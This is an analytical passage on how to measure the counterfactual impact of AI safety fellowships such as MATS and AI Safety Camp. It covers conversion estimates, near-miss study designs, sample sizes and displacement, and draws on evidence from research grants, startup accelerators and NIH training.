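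### Estimates from less selective programmes

AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, puts people into small teams for part-time research projects. Its organisers commissioned an outside assessment, Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which tried to count the people who would not have become safety researchers without the camp. Arb examined the publication records of 101 participants from three online camps and surveyed alumni.

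| Who counts as a new researcher | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People with publications on AI or AI safety after the camp but none before | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| Those among the 21 who plausibly changed career, after removing people with earlier research experience | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same four, if nobody who ignored the survey was converted | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

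Arb Research preferred the 7.9% figure and concluded, with 70% confidence, that the camp converts 5–10% of participants. Another eight survey respondents said the camp had nudged them towards safety research but that they were already heading there.

The count of eight could be too high or too low. Some of the eight might have entered the field anyway, because people who apply to a safety camp are already interested in safety. The filter would also have removed any experienced researcher from another part of AI who switched because of the camp. Even if the assessors classified everyone correctly, the sample is small, and eight out of 101 has a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%.

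The cost estimates vary just as much. A budget of $60,000 to $300,000 for 100 participants and a conversion rate of 5–10% imply a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher. Arb Research gave a central range of $12,000 to $30,000. If the conversion rate were 1.6%, the cost would be about $37,000 to $187,000.

Two of Arb's directors had attended the camp and commented on the report before publication. Sam Holton, who did the assessment, had no such connection and had expected to find almost nobody whose path had changed.

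BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, gives another estimate in *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*. Its staff read the career plans of the 342 people they had accepted and later searched for signs of what each was doing. They judged that 18 had already been working on AI safety when they were accepted. Another 105 started afterwards, but BlueDot credited the course with only about 20 of these and thought it had sped up the other 85. Crediting the course with all 105 would therefore have overstated the number of people it brought into the field about fivefold.

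Twenty people is about 6% of those accepted, close to the estimate for AI Safety Camp. But BlueDot was evaluating its own course. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run it, has written that organisers can never know which steps people took because of the course, since people chose it out of existing interest.

Neither figure can be applied directly to MATS. A participant in the discussion of the camp assessment recalled that the first camp admitted about 80% of applicants. A programme that accepts 5% probably gets more people who could have found another way into the field, which would lower its conversion rate. But it also gives them far more time and help, which could raise the rate.

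ML4Good, which runs eight-day residential bootcamps, said the audit prompted it to publish an impact assessment it had previously used in a funding application. It published the assessment the day before replying to the audit. The assessment includes a response rate, the full cost per outcome and an attempt to adjust for people who didn't respond. ML4Good chose the outcome measures before surveying alumni but not before the bootcamps. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good aims to include one for its next cohort.

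### When several programmes can claim the same person

Christopher Clay compiled profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine fellowships, including MATS and GovAI. Of these, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one beforehand and 72 had done one afterwards, so at least 13 had done both.

Of 218 MATS fellows, 33 had already done another fellowship and 15 did one later. Of 84 fellows at ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, eight had already done another and 17 did one later, which suggests that some people use ERA as a step towards other programmes.

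If each programme counts everyone who later works in the field, together they will count some people two or three times. One researcher described leaving a job, spending four months on an AI Safety Camp project while taking an introductory course, and then joining MATS. All three programmes could include that person in their success rates. Each might have been necessary, but adding up their totals would count one researcher as three.

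The overlap also means that some MATS fellows would have joined another programme if MATS had not existed, so MATS adds less to the field than fellowships as a whole do. Clay's figures probably understate how many fellows had this alternative, because those who get a job straight after MATS have no reason to do a second fellowship.

### Speeding people up

Kidd objects to judging MATS by how many people entered the field because of it, since the program mainly aims to speed up strong applicants, many of whom might well have entered anyway. He thinks the realistic alternative for most of them is to apply for a grant, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answers their emails. He says fellows who already had research experience generally thought MATS was much better than their other options, or crucial for finding collaborators and co-founders.

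He also argues that the best applicants would presumably take a better option, such as a full-time job at a safety organisation, if they had one. This inference about which option fellows preferred is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much worse their second choice was. Someone who turned down another good fellowship for MATS may have gained very little.

Getting someone into the field sooner is still a real benefit. The research that a programme adds per fellow, measured in years of work, is roughly

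gain = c × H + a × d

Here c is the share of fellows who would never have entered the field without the fellowship, and H is the number of years they go on to work in it. The share who would have entered later is a, and d is how many years earlier, on average, they enter because of the programme.

Suppose 90 of 100 fellows go into AI safety. Ten of them would otherwise have done something else and will each spend five years in the field, which adds 50 years of research. The other 80 would have started nine months later without the fellowship, which adds 60 years. In this example, earlier starts add slightly more research time than new entrants do. Another programme with the same 90% placement rate would add no research time if all 90 fellows would have started on the same date without it.

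Kidd expects AI to match human abilities within a few years, which makes speed more important. If the ten converts had only three useful years ahead of them, they would add 30 years of research, while the nine months saved for everyone else would still add 60.

A fellowship also delays employment for any fellow who could have started a job when the programme began. The time isn't wasted, since they do research during the fellowship, but a job that starts when the programme ends should count as an acceleration only if the fellow would otherwise have had to wait longer for it.

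Thomas-Walters welcomed Kidd's emphasis on speed because it makes the fellowship's effect easier to study. Public career profiles usually show when someone started a job, so a researcher could compare how long fellows and rejected applicants took to get their first role. The comparison would have to continue for several years. If 70% of fellows and 50% of rejected applicants had safety jobs after 18 months, but 75% of each group had them after four years, the programme would have saved people time without bringing more of them into the field.

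### What we know about rejected applicants

The only public evidence on the people MATS rejected comes from those who applied again. In summer 2026, streams ranked them more than twice as often as first-timers (15.2% against 6.2%), according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

The table in the analysis contradicts its text, which attributes most of this gap to the early stages of selection and says that streams don't see the two groups very differently. On the empirical track, returning applicants were about 1.6 times as likely as first-timers to reach the streams and, once there, about 1.8 times as likely to get a ranking (25.9% against 14.6%). Yet the two groups' average composite scores were almost the same, at 2.51 and 2.44, so streams saw something in returning applicants that the composite largely didn't measure.

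Returning applicants may have become better researchers since their last attempt. If so, people can improve a good deal without the fellowship, which would weaken the claim that MATS fellows needed it. But returning applicants may also have been stronger from the start, if those who came close were more likely to reapply, or they may have learned what mentors want to read. MATS did not record which cohort each person had applied to before, so it can't compare their old applications with their new ones. That comparison would show whether each person's scores had risen, though practice at applying could also raise them.

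These figures also leave out the most relevant rejected applicants, those who entered the field without a fellowship. Someone who got a safety job six months after MATS rejected them would probably not apply again, so we can't use the results of people who reapplied to estimate how many others entered the field this way.

Future Academy, a related programme, was a free six-month course in 2022–23 for students and early-career people who were mostly new to effective altruism. For Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective*, the organisers sent a survey and a $20 gift card to the top 30 people they had rejected, apart from those already heavily involved in the movement, and 14 replied. Among fellows, 92% said they had changed their careers in ways they thought would do more good, compared with 71% of the rejected applicants who replied.

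Without the second number, a reader might have credited the programme with nearly all of the first. The 21-point difference between them is very uncertain. If 18 fellows answered, as they did on another question, the 95% interval runs from about −6 to +48 points. More than half of the rejected group didn't reply, and Impact Academy says its assessment of them could have been much more rigorous. Still, a small programme got a comparison group for at most a few hundred dollars in gift cards.

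### How a near-miss study would work

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people just above and just below the admission cutoff. Nearly every programme in the audit already has what it needs, because it scores applicants, rejects most of them and keeps their contact details. The study would go like this:

1. The programme chooses its outcome before anyone looks at the data and publishes the choice. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure.
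2. It takes the scores of everyone near the cutoff, whether or not they got in. Because it collected the scores for another purpose, it needs fresh consent or a documented legal justification for using them, and should remove names from the data. For future cohorts, it could add a consent box to the application form.
3. Someone who doesn't know who got in looks up what each person is doing, using career profiles and conference proceedings. This avoids relying on rejected applicants to answer a survey.
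4. The researchers compare the two groups.

Applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff are probably about equally capable, so if those above it are much more likely to have a safety job 18 months later, the programme is the most likely reason.

The simplest version takes the average outcome in each group and subtracts. This slightly favours the programme, because the people it accepted are probably a little better on average. A regression discontinuity design corrects for that by plotting outcomes against scores and fitting a line on each side of the cutoff. The effect is the size of the jump between the lines:

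effect = outcome just above the cutoff − outcome just below it

Some people turn down their offers, and some on the waitlist get in. Suppose 90% of applicants just above the cutoff attend, compared with 10% of those just below it, and the employment rate is 12 points higher just above the cutoff. The difference in attendance is 80 points, so the fellowship's effect on the employment rate of people who attended because they were above the cutoff is 12 ÷ 0.80 = 15 points.

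MATS would be slightly harder to study because each stream ranks its own applicants, so a researcher would have to measure how far each person was from the last available place in a stream. The 63 people on the summer 2026 waitlist are a natural comparison group because streams had ranked all of them. The composite cutoff earlier in the process would be much less useful, since most people above it never got an offer.

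Comparing fellows just above the cutoff with applicants just below it removes most of the difference in prior ability, but it can't show why the fellows did better, because they got training, a credential and contacts all at once. A fellow's job also counts as a gain in this comparison even if it would otherwise have gone to an equally good person, who might be one of the applicants just below the cutoff.

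Near-miss applicants may also join other fellowships, which would narrow the gap between them and the fellows. Suppose any good fellowship raises the chance of getting a safety job by 20 percentage points, and 30% of near-miss applicants join another one. The gap would then be only 14 points. That would be the right figure for a funder deciding whether to support this programme, but it would understate the value of fellowships in general.

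### How many people it would take

For the simple comparison, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true employment rates in the two groups, and the constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 70% of fellows and 50% of near-miss applicants get safety jobs, the study needs about 90 people in each group. If the rates are 70% and 60%, it needs about 350 in each group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample size.

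A discontinuity design needs more people because it has to separate the effect of getting in from the effect of having a higher score, and everyone admitted scored higher than those rejected. If scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cutoff, it needs four times as many, or about 360 and 1,400 per group in these two cases.

One MATS cohort is too small for either version. The simple comparison, between the 63 people on the waitlist and the 63 lowest-ranked people who got offers, could reliably distinguish 70% from about 46%, but not from 60%. If every cohort had a waitlist of that size, MATS would have enough people to detect a 20-point difference after two cohorts and a 10-point difference after six, which would take two years at its current pace. LASR Labs, with 12 to 16 fellows at a time, would need more than twenty cohorts to reach 350 fellows, even if it counted every fellow as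 close to the cutoff.

Small programmes would therefore have to combine their data. Thomas-Walters recommends this, while accepting that a pooled study would provide less information about any individual programme. The programmes would also have to agree on what counts as a safety job, which seems achievable but has not happened yet.

Too small a study could mislead people into thinking that fellowships don't work. Suppose the one-cohort study found rates of 70% and 60%. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about −7 to +27 points, which includes both zero and an effect large enough to justify a lot of spending. The study should report the whole range, and funders could combine it with what they already believe.

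A programme that analysed its own past data could also choose the most flattering outcome measure, or publish only if the results were favourable. Publishing the analysis plan in advance would make both harder to hide.

### If a few fellows matter most

The hardest objection to answer is that a near-miss study compares the wrong people. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants, some of them for ML4Good, argued that its bootcamps exist mainly for the three best participants in a group of about 15. Those three may well do more good than the other 12 combined. A near-miss study would compare the 15th person with the 16th and provide no evidence about the top three, who would have got in under almost any selection process.

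Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. They may do a lot of good but owe little of it to the programme, so the programme could help people near the cutoff most. Thomas-Walters added that a funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60 needs to know about these people, though the result wouldn't settle whether the programme should exist.

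Both could be right about who benefits, and the objection would still matter. Suppose one fellow in a cohort of 60 does as much good as the other 59 put together. Getting that fellow started a month earlier is worth as much as doing the same for all 59 others. A programme could therefore produce most of its value through its best fellow while barely helping them. If Hobbhahn is right that Apollo would not exist without MATS, then MATS has sometimes helped such people a great deal.

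The objection depends on programmes being able to tell in advance who the top people are. The ML4Good selector couldn't recall anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted who had ended up in the top tenth. This is weak evidence of good ranking, because the bottom tenth of a group of 15 is only one or two people, and nine in ten of them would finish outside the top tenth even if the ratings were random. The senior researcher whose ratings LawrenceC published had at first found the two most promising people unremarkable. If the top people are that hard to spot early, some are near the cutoff, and a large enough study would include them on both sides. Measuring their effect would take a much larger sample, though, because the result would depend on a handful of people.

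Case histories may be a better way to study the top fellows. A researcher could ask founders and other prominent alumni what offers they had at the time, then check with the people who made those offers. This would not show what percentage of fellows would have entered the field anyway, but it would be better evidence than a testimonial.

### The argument over a lottery

Admitting applicants at random would give the clearest result, because those admitted and those turned away would otherwise differ only by chance. Athey and Palikot (2022) used this method for an oversubscribed mentoring programme for women in Poland who wanted to move into technology jobs. A commenter on the audit, who has a background in global health, suggested that MATS do the same for one round by choosing at random among its best applicants.

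Kidd thought this would sacrifice too much, because every cohort matters if powerful AI is only a few years away, and slightly worse fellows would waste the best mentors' time. MATS doesn't pay its mentors, and Kidd said it can't make them work with people they don't want. Kidd called the mentors, not the fellows, the programme's "main client". The results would also come late, since the most important outcomes, such as new organisations and senior hires, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the programme.

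Kidd also made the case for a trial. He accepted that MATS might be selecting badly without knowing it, and that good evidence could persuade mentors to choose differently. He suggested looking for faster measures, such as having experts judge fellows' research at the end of the programme, or building a database of everyone in the field and tracing how they got there.

A lottery could decide only some of the places. In summer 2026, MATS could have guaranteed places to the 63 people its streams ranked highest and drawn lots for the other 63 places among the remaining 126 ranked applicants. About 32 places, a quarter of the cohort, would have gone to people from the waitlist. Each stream would need its own draw, because someone suited to interpretability may not suit a biosecurity mentor, and the most sought-after mentors could opt out. Any loss in the quality of the cohort would depend on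 how much better a stream's last choice is than the next person on its list. Admissions scores are weak predictors, which suggests that the difference is often small.

Thomas-Walters pointed out that a study of past applicants avoids these drawbacks, since no mentor has to take anyone they didn't choose. It seems sensible to do that study first. A lottery's main advantage is that it could help separate the effects of training from those of certification. One commenter suggested giving applicants who lost the draw a certificate saying they had been good enough to get in. If employers took the certificate seriously, these applicants would have much of the credential without the training, so a programme that mainly certifies people would show only a small gap between them and the applicants who won.

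## What studies of similar programmes in other fields found

Economists have given people in labour markets outside AI safety credible evidence of their ability, without teaching them much, to see how employers would respond. No AI safety fellowship has tried something similar by giving rejected applicants a certificate. Other studies have compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for research grants, startup programmes and medical research training.

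### Information without training

Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, asked whether newcomers struggle to find work because they lack skill or because nobody has seen them work. Pallais advertised ten-hour data-entry jobs on oDesk, a website where employers hired remote workers and had to rate them publicly afterwards. Pallais offered jobs to 952 people, chosen at random from the 3,767 who applied asking for $3 an hour or less. Everyone who took a job got a score out of five. Half also got the kind of vague comment usual on the site, while the other half got details of their speed, accuracy and punctuality if they had scored at least four.

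Over the next two months, 30% of newcomers with an ordinary review found more work, compared with 12% of newcomers whom Pallais hadn't hired. The reviewed newcomers earned $27 on average, and the others earned $10. An ordinary review had no measurable effect on people who had already worked on the site, but a detailed one raised their average earnings from $101 to $187.

Both groups did the same work, so skills learned on the job can't explain why people with detailed reviews earned more. Newcomers may have benefited from a first job partly because they learned skills, although ten hours of data entry probably taught them little. The job also didn't improve their prospects until their reviews appeared. Before then, employers could see that they had been hired but not how well they had done the work.

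A mentor's reference might therefore help a fellow more than the programme's name does. But getting into a fellowship that rejects 95% of applicants could be much stronger evidence of ability than getting a $3-an-hour data-entry job. Detailed reviews also hurt people who had performed poorly, so franker references would probably make some fellows worse off.

Pallais's explanation for why employers provide too little of this information resembles Becker's argument about general training. Once a review is public, rival employers can use it too, and the worker gets much of the benefit through higher pay, so the employer who first hired the newcomer can't recover the cost. Pallais spent an average of $16.64 per worker and had no use for the finished work, but the jobs raised workers' earnings by about $20 within two months.

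Pallais compared the site's 74 job categories to check whether that gain came at other workers' expense. Total employment rose and wages fell in the categories most affected by the experiment, relative to the others. This suggests that the workers didn't simply take jobs from equally good competitors, but Pallais hadn't randomised this comparison, and some competitors probably earned less.

*Job Search and Hiring with Two-sided Limited Information about Workseekers' Skills* (Carranza, Garlick and colleagues, 2020) reports on a study that gave jobseekers in South Africa skill certificates they could show to employers. Over the next three to four months, the certificates raised employment by 5 percentage points (17%), weekly earnings by 34% and hourly wages by 20%.

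The jobseekers also changed their beliefs about their own skills and looked for jobs that they thought would value those skills. This experiment alone therefore couldn't show whether the employers' or the jobseekers' lack of information had been the problem. A fellow might benefit in the same way from finding out that she is better at engineering than at choosing research questions, even if she hasn't improved at either.

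### Early-career research grants

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch grant of €250,000 for people who had recently finished a doctorate. The funder gives grants strictly in order of review scores, so Bol and colleagues could compare the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers:

| Outcome | Just missed the grant | Just won it |
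|---|---|---|
| Applied for the next grant, for mid-career researchers | 40% | 59% |
| Won that grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Within eight years, applicants who narrowly won the grant had also received about €180,000 more in later funding than those who narrowly missed it, not counting the grant itself. But the grant did not measurably increase their publications or citations, which suggests that greater skill doesn't explain the extra funding.

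Part of the difference arose because narrow losers applied for the next grant less often than winners. If they had applied as often, and succeeded at the same rate as the losers who did apply, about 15% would have won it, closing 5 of the 16 percentage points between the groups. The rest of the gap reflects a higher success rate among winners who applied, 44% against 25% for losers who applied. The first grant may have impressed reviewers, which would be certification, or it may have given winners time to write a better proposal.

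The effect seems to be much smaller elsewhere. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a replication by the Research on Research Institute and others, covered 14 programmes from six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26% of early winners later got another grant, compared with 15% of losers. Near the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference that could be due to chance. Comparing all winners with all losers would therefore have greatly exaggerated the value of the first grant. Previous winners were again more likely to apply, but their review scores were no better. The replication followed only people who applied to the same funder again, so it would have missed losers who found money elsewhere.

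The evidence therefore supports persistence better than certification as an explanation for the grants' effects. Persistence also complicates the proposed comparison of fellows with near-miss applicants. If some applicants give up on AI safety because a fellowship rejected them, the gap between the groups will include the harm done by rejection and so overstate the programme's benefit.

### Startup accelerators

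An accelerator takes in a group of startups, usually for about three months, and gives them some money and a lot of advice. At the end, the founders present their companies to investors. Economists disagree about whether accelerators teach startups, certify them or just pick promising ones.

*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) studies Start-Up Chile, a government programme that gives startups about $40,000 and shared office space for six months. Two months in, startups can give a five-minute pitch for a place in a smaller "entrepreneurship school", and about one in five gets in. The programme has one cutoff for money and office space and another for the school, which gave Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee an unusual chance to separate the effects of money from those of instruction. Over seven cohorts, 616 of 3,258 applicants took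 part in the main programme.

Participants later raised money more often than rejected applicants did. But when Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee compared startups near the first cutoff, they found that money and office space had no clear effect on fundraising, growth or survival. We would expect this if the programme had chosen promising startups and added little to them.

But the comparison was imprecise. The Chilean government favoured some lower-ranked startups, and some of those it selected declined, so ranking above the cutoff raised the chance of taking part by only about 17 percentage points. Estimating the effect on participants therefore requires dividing the difference at the cutoff by 0.17, which also makes the random error about six times as large.

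The school seemed to help a great deal. Startups that attended because they were just above its cutoff raised an average of $112,000 instead of $37,000, and had 1.8 employees instead of 0.9. But only 59 startups in the data attended the school. The employment result was also fairly weak, and its p-value rose from 0.095 to 0.160 when one influential startup was removed. Leatherbee was on the programme's advisory board at the time.

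Even if the effect is real, it may not have come from teaching. The school gave founders monthly half-hour meetings with staff, peers and industry experts, who held them to the goals they had set. It also advertised them on the programme's website and introduced them to prominent visitors. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee say they can't tell how much of the effect came from higher productivity and how much from certification. A few half-hour meetings seem unlikely to triple the money a company raises, so publicity and introductions may account for much of the effect.

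The pitch scores used to choose startups for the school barely predicted how the startups would do. Being selected therefore gave investors little information about a company, although investors may not have known that.

Hallen, Cohen and Bingham (2019), in *Do Accelerators Work?*, tried to test the competing explanations directly. They got confidential records from three leading American accelerators for four cohorts in 2011 and 2012. About 3,100 startups had applied, and the accelerators had accepted 45 (about 1.5%) and almost accepted another 217. One director described a meeting that lasted until three in the morning because the finalists were so hard to separate. The table shows how participants compared with similar startups that narrowly missed out:

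| Cohort | Still operating or acquired | Later funding | Web traffic after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, 2012 | +26.1 points | +171% | +917% |
| E, 2012 | +31.5 points | +47% | +705% |
| X, 2012 | +34.5 points | +47% | +88% |
| E, 2011 | +20.8 points | No clear effect | −33% |

The accelerators hadn't ranked their finalists, so the researchers couldn't compare those on either side of a cutoff. Instead, they used founders' backgrounds and earlier web traffic to estimate each startup's probability p of taking part. They then weighted participants by 1/p and the others by 1/(1 − p). This gives more weight to participants that looked unlikely to get in and to rejected startups that looked likely to.

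The finalists differed more than the directors thought. Having a founder who had previously raised venture capital increased a finalist's chance of taking part from about 14% to 69%. The weights adjust for this, but directors may also have noticed strengths that the data don't include. Each cohort had only about eleven participants, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

Hallen and colleagues tested for signalling by examining which startups gained most from accelerators. If accelerators mainly certified startups, they should help less when investors already know more about the founders. Instead, participation raised later funding by a further 89% when the team included a founder who had already started other companies. Startups with more web traffic beforehand also gained more. Both results are contrary to what signalling predicts and consistent with experienced founders learning more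 from the advice.

The test doesn't rule out certification. Experienced founders might be better at using a credential to raise money, for example because they already know investors. The researchers also left out the cohort that had shown no effect on funding. Even so, someone could run the same test on fellowships. If fellowships mainly certify people, they should help a physicist with no record in the field more than someone who already has three machine learning papers.

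Hallen and colleagues also used more than 70 interviews, mostly with founders, mentors and directors, to explain how accelerators might teach. Founders consulted many outsiders in a short time, which gave them new ideas and helped them avoid spending months on bad ones. Nanda describes pressing fellows to abandon dead ends for much the same reason.

Accelerators can also help founders decide whether to continue. Yu found in *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?* that companies in accelerators closed earlier and more often than others, and had raised less money by the time they closed. Hallen and colleagues, by contrast, found that companies in accelerators survived more often. Closing a bad company early can be a good result. A fellow who learns in three months that research doesn't suit her may also have gained something, although she would count as a failure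 in a placement rate.

These results vary too much to support a general claim that accelerators work. In *Beyond Demo Day*, Baek and Hegde (2026) studied about 750,000 American startups and 329 accelerators. Their method, which economists also use to measure how much teachers add to pupils' progress, is meant to account for better startups getting into better programmes. They found that most accelerators left companies worse off than if they hadn't taken part, while a few produced large gains. The Next Web's *Most accelerators make startups worse. What do the good ones do?* puts the share that do harm at 60% to 80%. The best accelerators also led weaker companies to close sooner, which partly supports Yu's account.

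Hallen and colleagues chose leading accelerators, so they may have studied mostly the successful minority. Even among these, one had no clear effect on funding in 2011 but a substantial effect in 2012. A good result for MATS would therefore be weak evidence about a new fellowship that copied its format, and one good cohort might be weak evidence about the next.

A study of 6,723 startups in 281 accelerators, described in Strategic Management Explorer, also found much larger gains for founders who already had extensive knowledge and experience. This gives some support to Kidd's policy of choosing the best people.

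### Research training for doctors

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran a programme that was much closer to a research apprenticeship. New doctors spent two to three years on its campus doing research under its scientists. The programme counted as military service, so during the Vietnam War many doctors applied to avoid the draft rather than to become researchers. After the draft ended, the number of trainees fell from 229 in 1973 to 108 in 1976.

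*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) used old index cards to identify 3,075 male doctors whom NIH had interviewed for a research training programme between 1965 and 1975, and traced their careers. It compared those who attended with similar applicants who had passed the first stage of selection but didn't get in. The military draft made this comparison more useful because it brought in applicants who would otherwise have gone straight into treating patients, whereas in most research programmes nearly everyone who applies already wants a research career.

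Azoulay and colleagues found that trainees were about twice as likely to choose research positions and less likely to leave research later for purely clinical work. Over their careers, they had more publications, citations and grants, and trained more people who became successful researchers.

The best evidence that the NIH programme taught its trainees something is the kind of research they did. NIH encouraged them to take questions from the ward to the laboratory and bring discoveries back to patients. Azoulay and colleagues found that trainees kept this style of research long after they left. A credential could have helped them get jobs and grants, but it wouldn't explain why they worked this way.

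However, NIH chose trainees after interviewing them rather than at random, and interviewers may have noticed an aptitude for this kind of research that the study couldn't measure. The alternative to the programme was also unusual. Anthony Fauci, who attended it and later led NIH's infectious disease institute, said he would otherwise have spent a few years in the Navy in Vietnam and then probably gone into private practice in New York. If many rejected applicants did something similar, comparing them with trainees partly measures the effect of spending those years away from research.

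### How similar are these programmes to a fellowship?

The American accelerators most resemble fellowships in form. They last three months, admit very few applicants, give each cohort many mentors and end with presentations. Y Combinator, the first of them, based its initial funding on graduate students' summer stipends.

Accelerators differ from fellowships mainly in what participants do afterwards. Founders keep working on the same company, so good advice about its product can directly raise its sales. Fellows often move to an employer's project, where advice about their old project is useful only if it taught them something more general. Accelerators also help founders practise persuading investors and introduce them to investors, so more funding is weaker evidence of skill than better research would be.

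The NIH programme is the closest in content, since experienced scientists supervised capable people who were often new to research. But it lasted about nine to thirteen times as long as the advertised twelve weeks of MATS, and three to five times as long as the average MATS stay including extensions. It also had more opportunity to change people's plans, because its applicants included many doctors with no strong interest in research, whereas people who apply to MATS have usually already decided to work on AI safety. So the large effect on career choice probably doesn't carry over to fellowships. The lasting effect on how people did research is more relevant, though three months may be too short to produce it.

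The Dutch grants offer the least evidence about mentoring, because they mainly provided money. Their benefits also grew slowly. Applicants who narrowly won a grant had received about €40,000 more in later funding than those who narrowly missed out after four years, and €180,000 more after eight. If Kidd is right that AI will match human abilities within a few years, fellows may not have time to gain a similar advantage. Discouragement could affect rejected applicants much sooner, although hundreds of them reapplied to MATS in 2026.

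The experiments with reviews and certificates measure the value of information most cleanly, but they took place in markets where employers knew very little about applicants. An AI safety employer can read a candidate's papers, set a work test and often call a mentor it already knows. Fellows have also passed a demanding selection process, so they probably differ less in ability than Pallais's workers, who were chosen at random. For both reasons, an AI safety employer may learn less from a reference than employers on oDesk learned from a detailed review. But hiring the wrong researcher can set a team back by months, so even a little information about a candidate could be very useful.

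## Would employers have hired someone equally good?

A fellow who gets a job adds to the field only as far as the post would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone weaker. Suppose a programme has 100 fellows and 80 of them find work in AI safety. Sixty would have done so anyway. The other 20 owe their jobs to the programme, but in half of those cases the employer would otherwise have hired an equally good person. The programme has then added ten researchers:

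added researchers = N × (p − q) × (1 − s) = 100 × (0.80 − 0.60) × 0.50 = 10

N is the number of fellows, p is the share who find work in the field, q is the share who would have found it anyway, and s is the share of the remaining posts that an equally good person would have filled. If the programme costs $50,000 per fellow, each placement costs $62,500, but each added researcher costs $500,000.

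The programme would add two researchers if employers would otherwise have filled 90% of the positions with someone equally good, and 18 if they would have done so for only 10%. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 audited programmes had published anything about this percentage.

Displacement also reduces the value of getting fellows into jobs sooner. A fellow who starts a job nine months early adds nothing in those months if someone equally good would otherwise have been doing it.

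The person who misses out may take another job and displace someone else. The chain ends when somebody leaves the field or takes a post that would have stayed empty. So the net effect depends on whether fellowships lead employers to fill more posts, or to fill them with better people. Total employment seemed to rise in Pallais's oDesk experiment, but data-entry workers need very little supervision, much less than junior researchers do.

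### Too few people to supervise

The employers MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 said there were many talented juniors but few senior people able to supervise them. Even a well-funded employer can take on only as many juniors as its senior staff can supervise. Most of those interviewed therefore wanted people who needed little supervision, and they were most willing to trust a candidate if they, or a colleague, had worked with that person. A few larger organisations had senior staff with time to spare, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

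This account is plausible and suggests that s could be high, though it rests on one interviewer's impressions, and MATS benefits if employers seem to need fellowships. If a senior researcher can spend 12 hours a week supervising and a typical junior needs four, she can take three juniors. A fourth who is just as good can be hired only in place of one of them.

A supervisor with twelve hours a week could take on four people if a fellowship taught them to manage with three hours each. Training can therefore create posts even when a shortage of supervision limits hiring. Screening could have the same effect by finding people who already need only three hours and whom she would otherwise have missed. Three months may not be enough to identify them, though. Some employers told MATS Research that fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well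 only under close supervision. Fellowships also use some of the time that mentors could have spent supervising junior colleagues.

### Two to five fellows for every new post

The estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 appears in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, in which staff at Constellation and Kairos, which supports student AI safety groups, announced a new programme. The estimate covers 20 research programmes and is partly extrapolated from figures up to late 2024. Several of these programmes, including SPAR and AI Safety Camp, are part-time, and the estimate may count people twice if they do two programmes in a year.

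In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview, Kidd estimated that the field grows about 25% a year. With his estimate of 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, that implies 500 to 1,000 new posts a year, or two to five fellows for each. Competition is probably less severe than that, because some fellows are students who don't want a job yet and people also leave existing posts. Still, many fellows who get jobs must be taking them from other capable people.

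Staff at Constellation and Kairos say that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants. They think additional researchers now bring smaller returns, especially outside the top 10%. An employer with 30 qualified applicants would lose little if one of them had never applied.

### Employers who still can't find people

By contrast, Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that hiring managers have money and clearly need staff but find it extremely hard to hire because so few applicants meet their bar. He said Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, was doubling. If an employer will hire everyone who meets its bar, a fellow who gets a job there doesn't take it from someone equally good.

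These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In a team that triples every year, new staff soon have to manage others. Kidd said this is what limits hiring, and that employers ask whether a person is good enough to justify the extra management. Someone can be qualified for the advertised job and still be unable to lead a project a year later. Also, the vacancies with dozens of qualified applicants were mainly at non-profits and think tanks, while Kidd's examples include an AI company.

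So s is probably lower for the strongest fellows than for typical ones. But the strongest fellows are also the most likely to have entered the field anyway, and the two effects can roughly cancel out. For example, if 95 of 100 very strong fellows get jobs and 90 would have got them anyway, the programme places five extra people. If equally good people would have filled a fifth of those five posts, the programme adds four researchers. If 70 of 100 typical fellows get jobs and 40 would have got them anyway, the programme places 30 extra people. If equally good people would have filled nine-tenths of those 30 posts, it adds three researchers. A programme can't tell which group to favour from placement rates, or even from a near-miss study that ignores displacement.

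### Posts outside research

Clay, who compiled the fellows' profiles, argues that the field trains too many of its newcomers for research. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, and only three were for people who didn't want to be researchers. A survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism found that the skills they most wanted in recruits included leadership, policy expertise and media engagement. Clay thinks someone at the 94th percentile in research might well be at the 99th in government or advocacy work. He argues that a research fellowship would reject them, and they might conclude that the field had no use for them.

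*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* reports that vacancies for jobs such as programme manager often draw hundreds of applications, but only zero to five applicants meet the core requirements. This suggests that a suitable person who takes one of these jobs is much less likely to displace someone equally good. The evidence is anecdotal, and it comes from Constellation and Kairos's announcement of a programme that trains people for these jobs.

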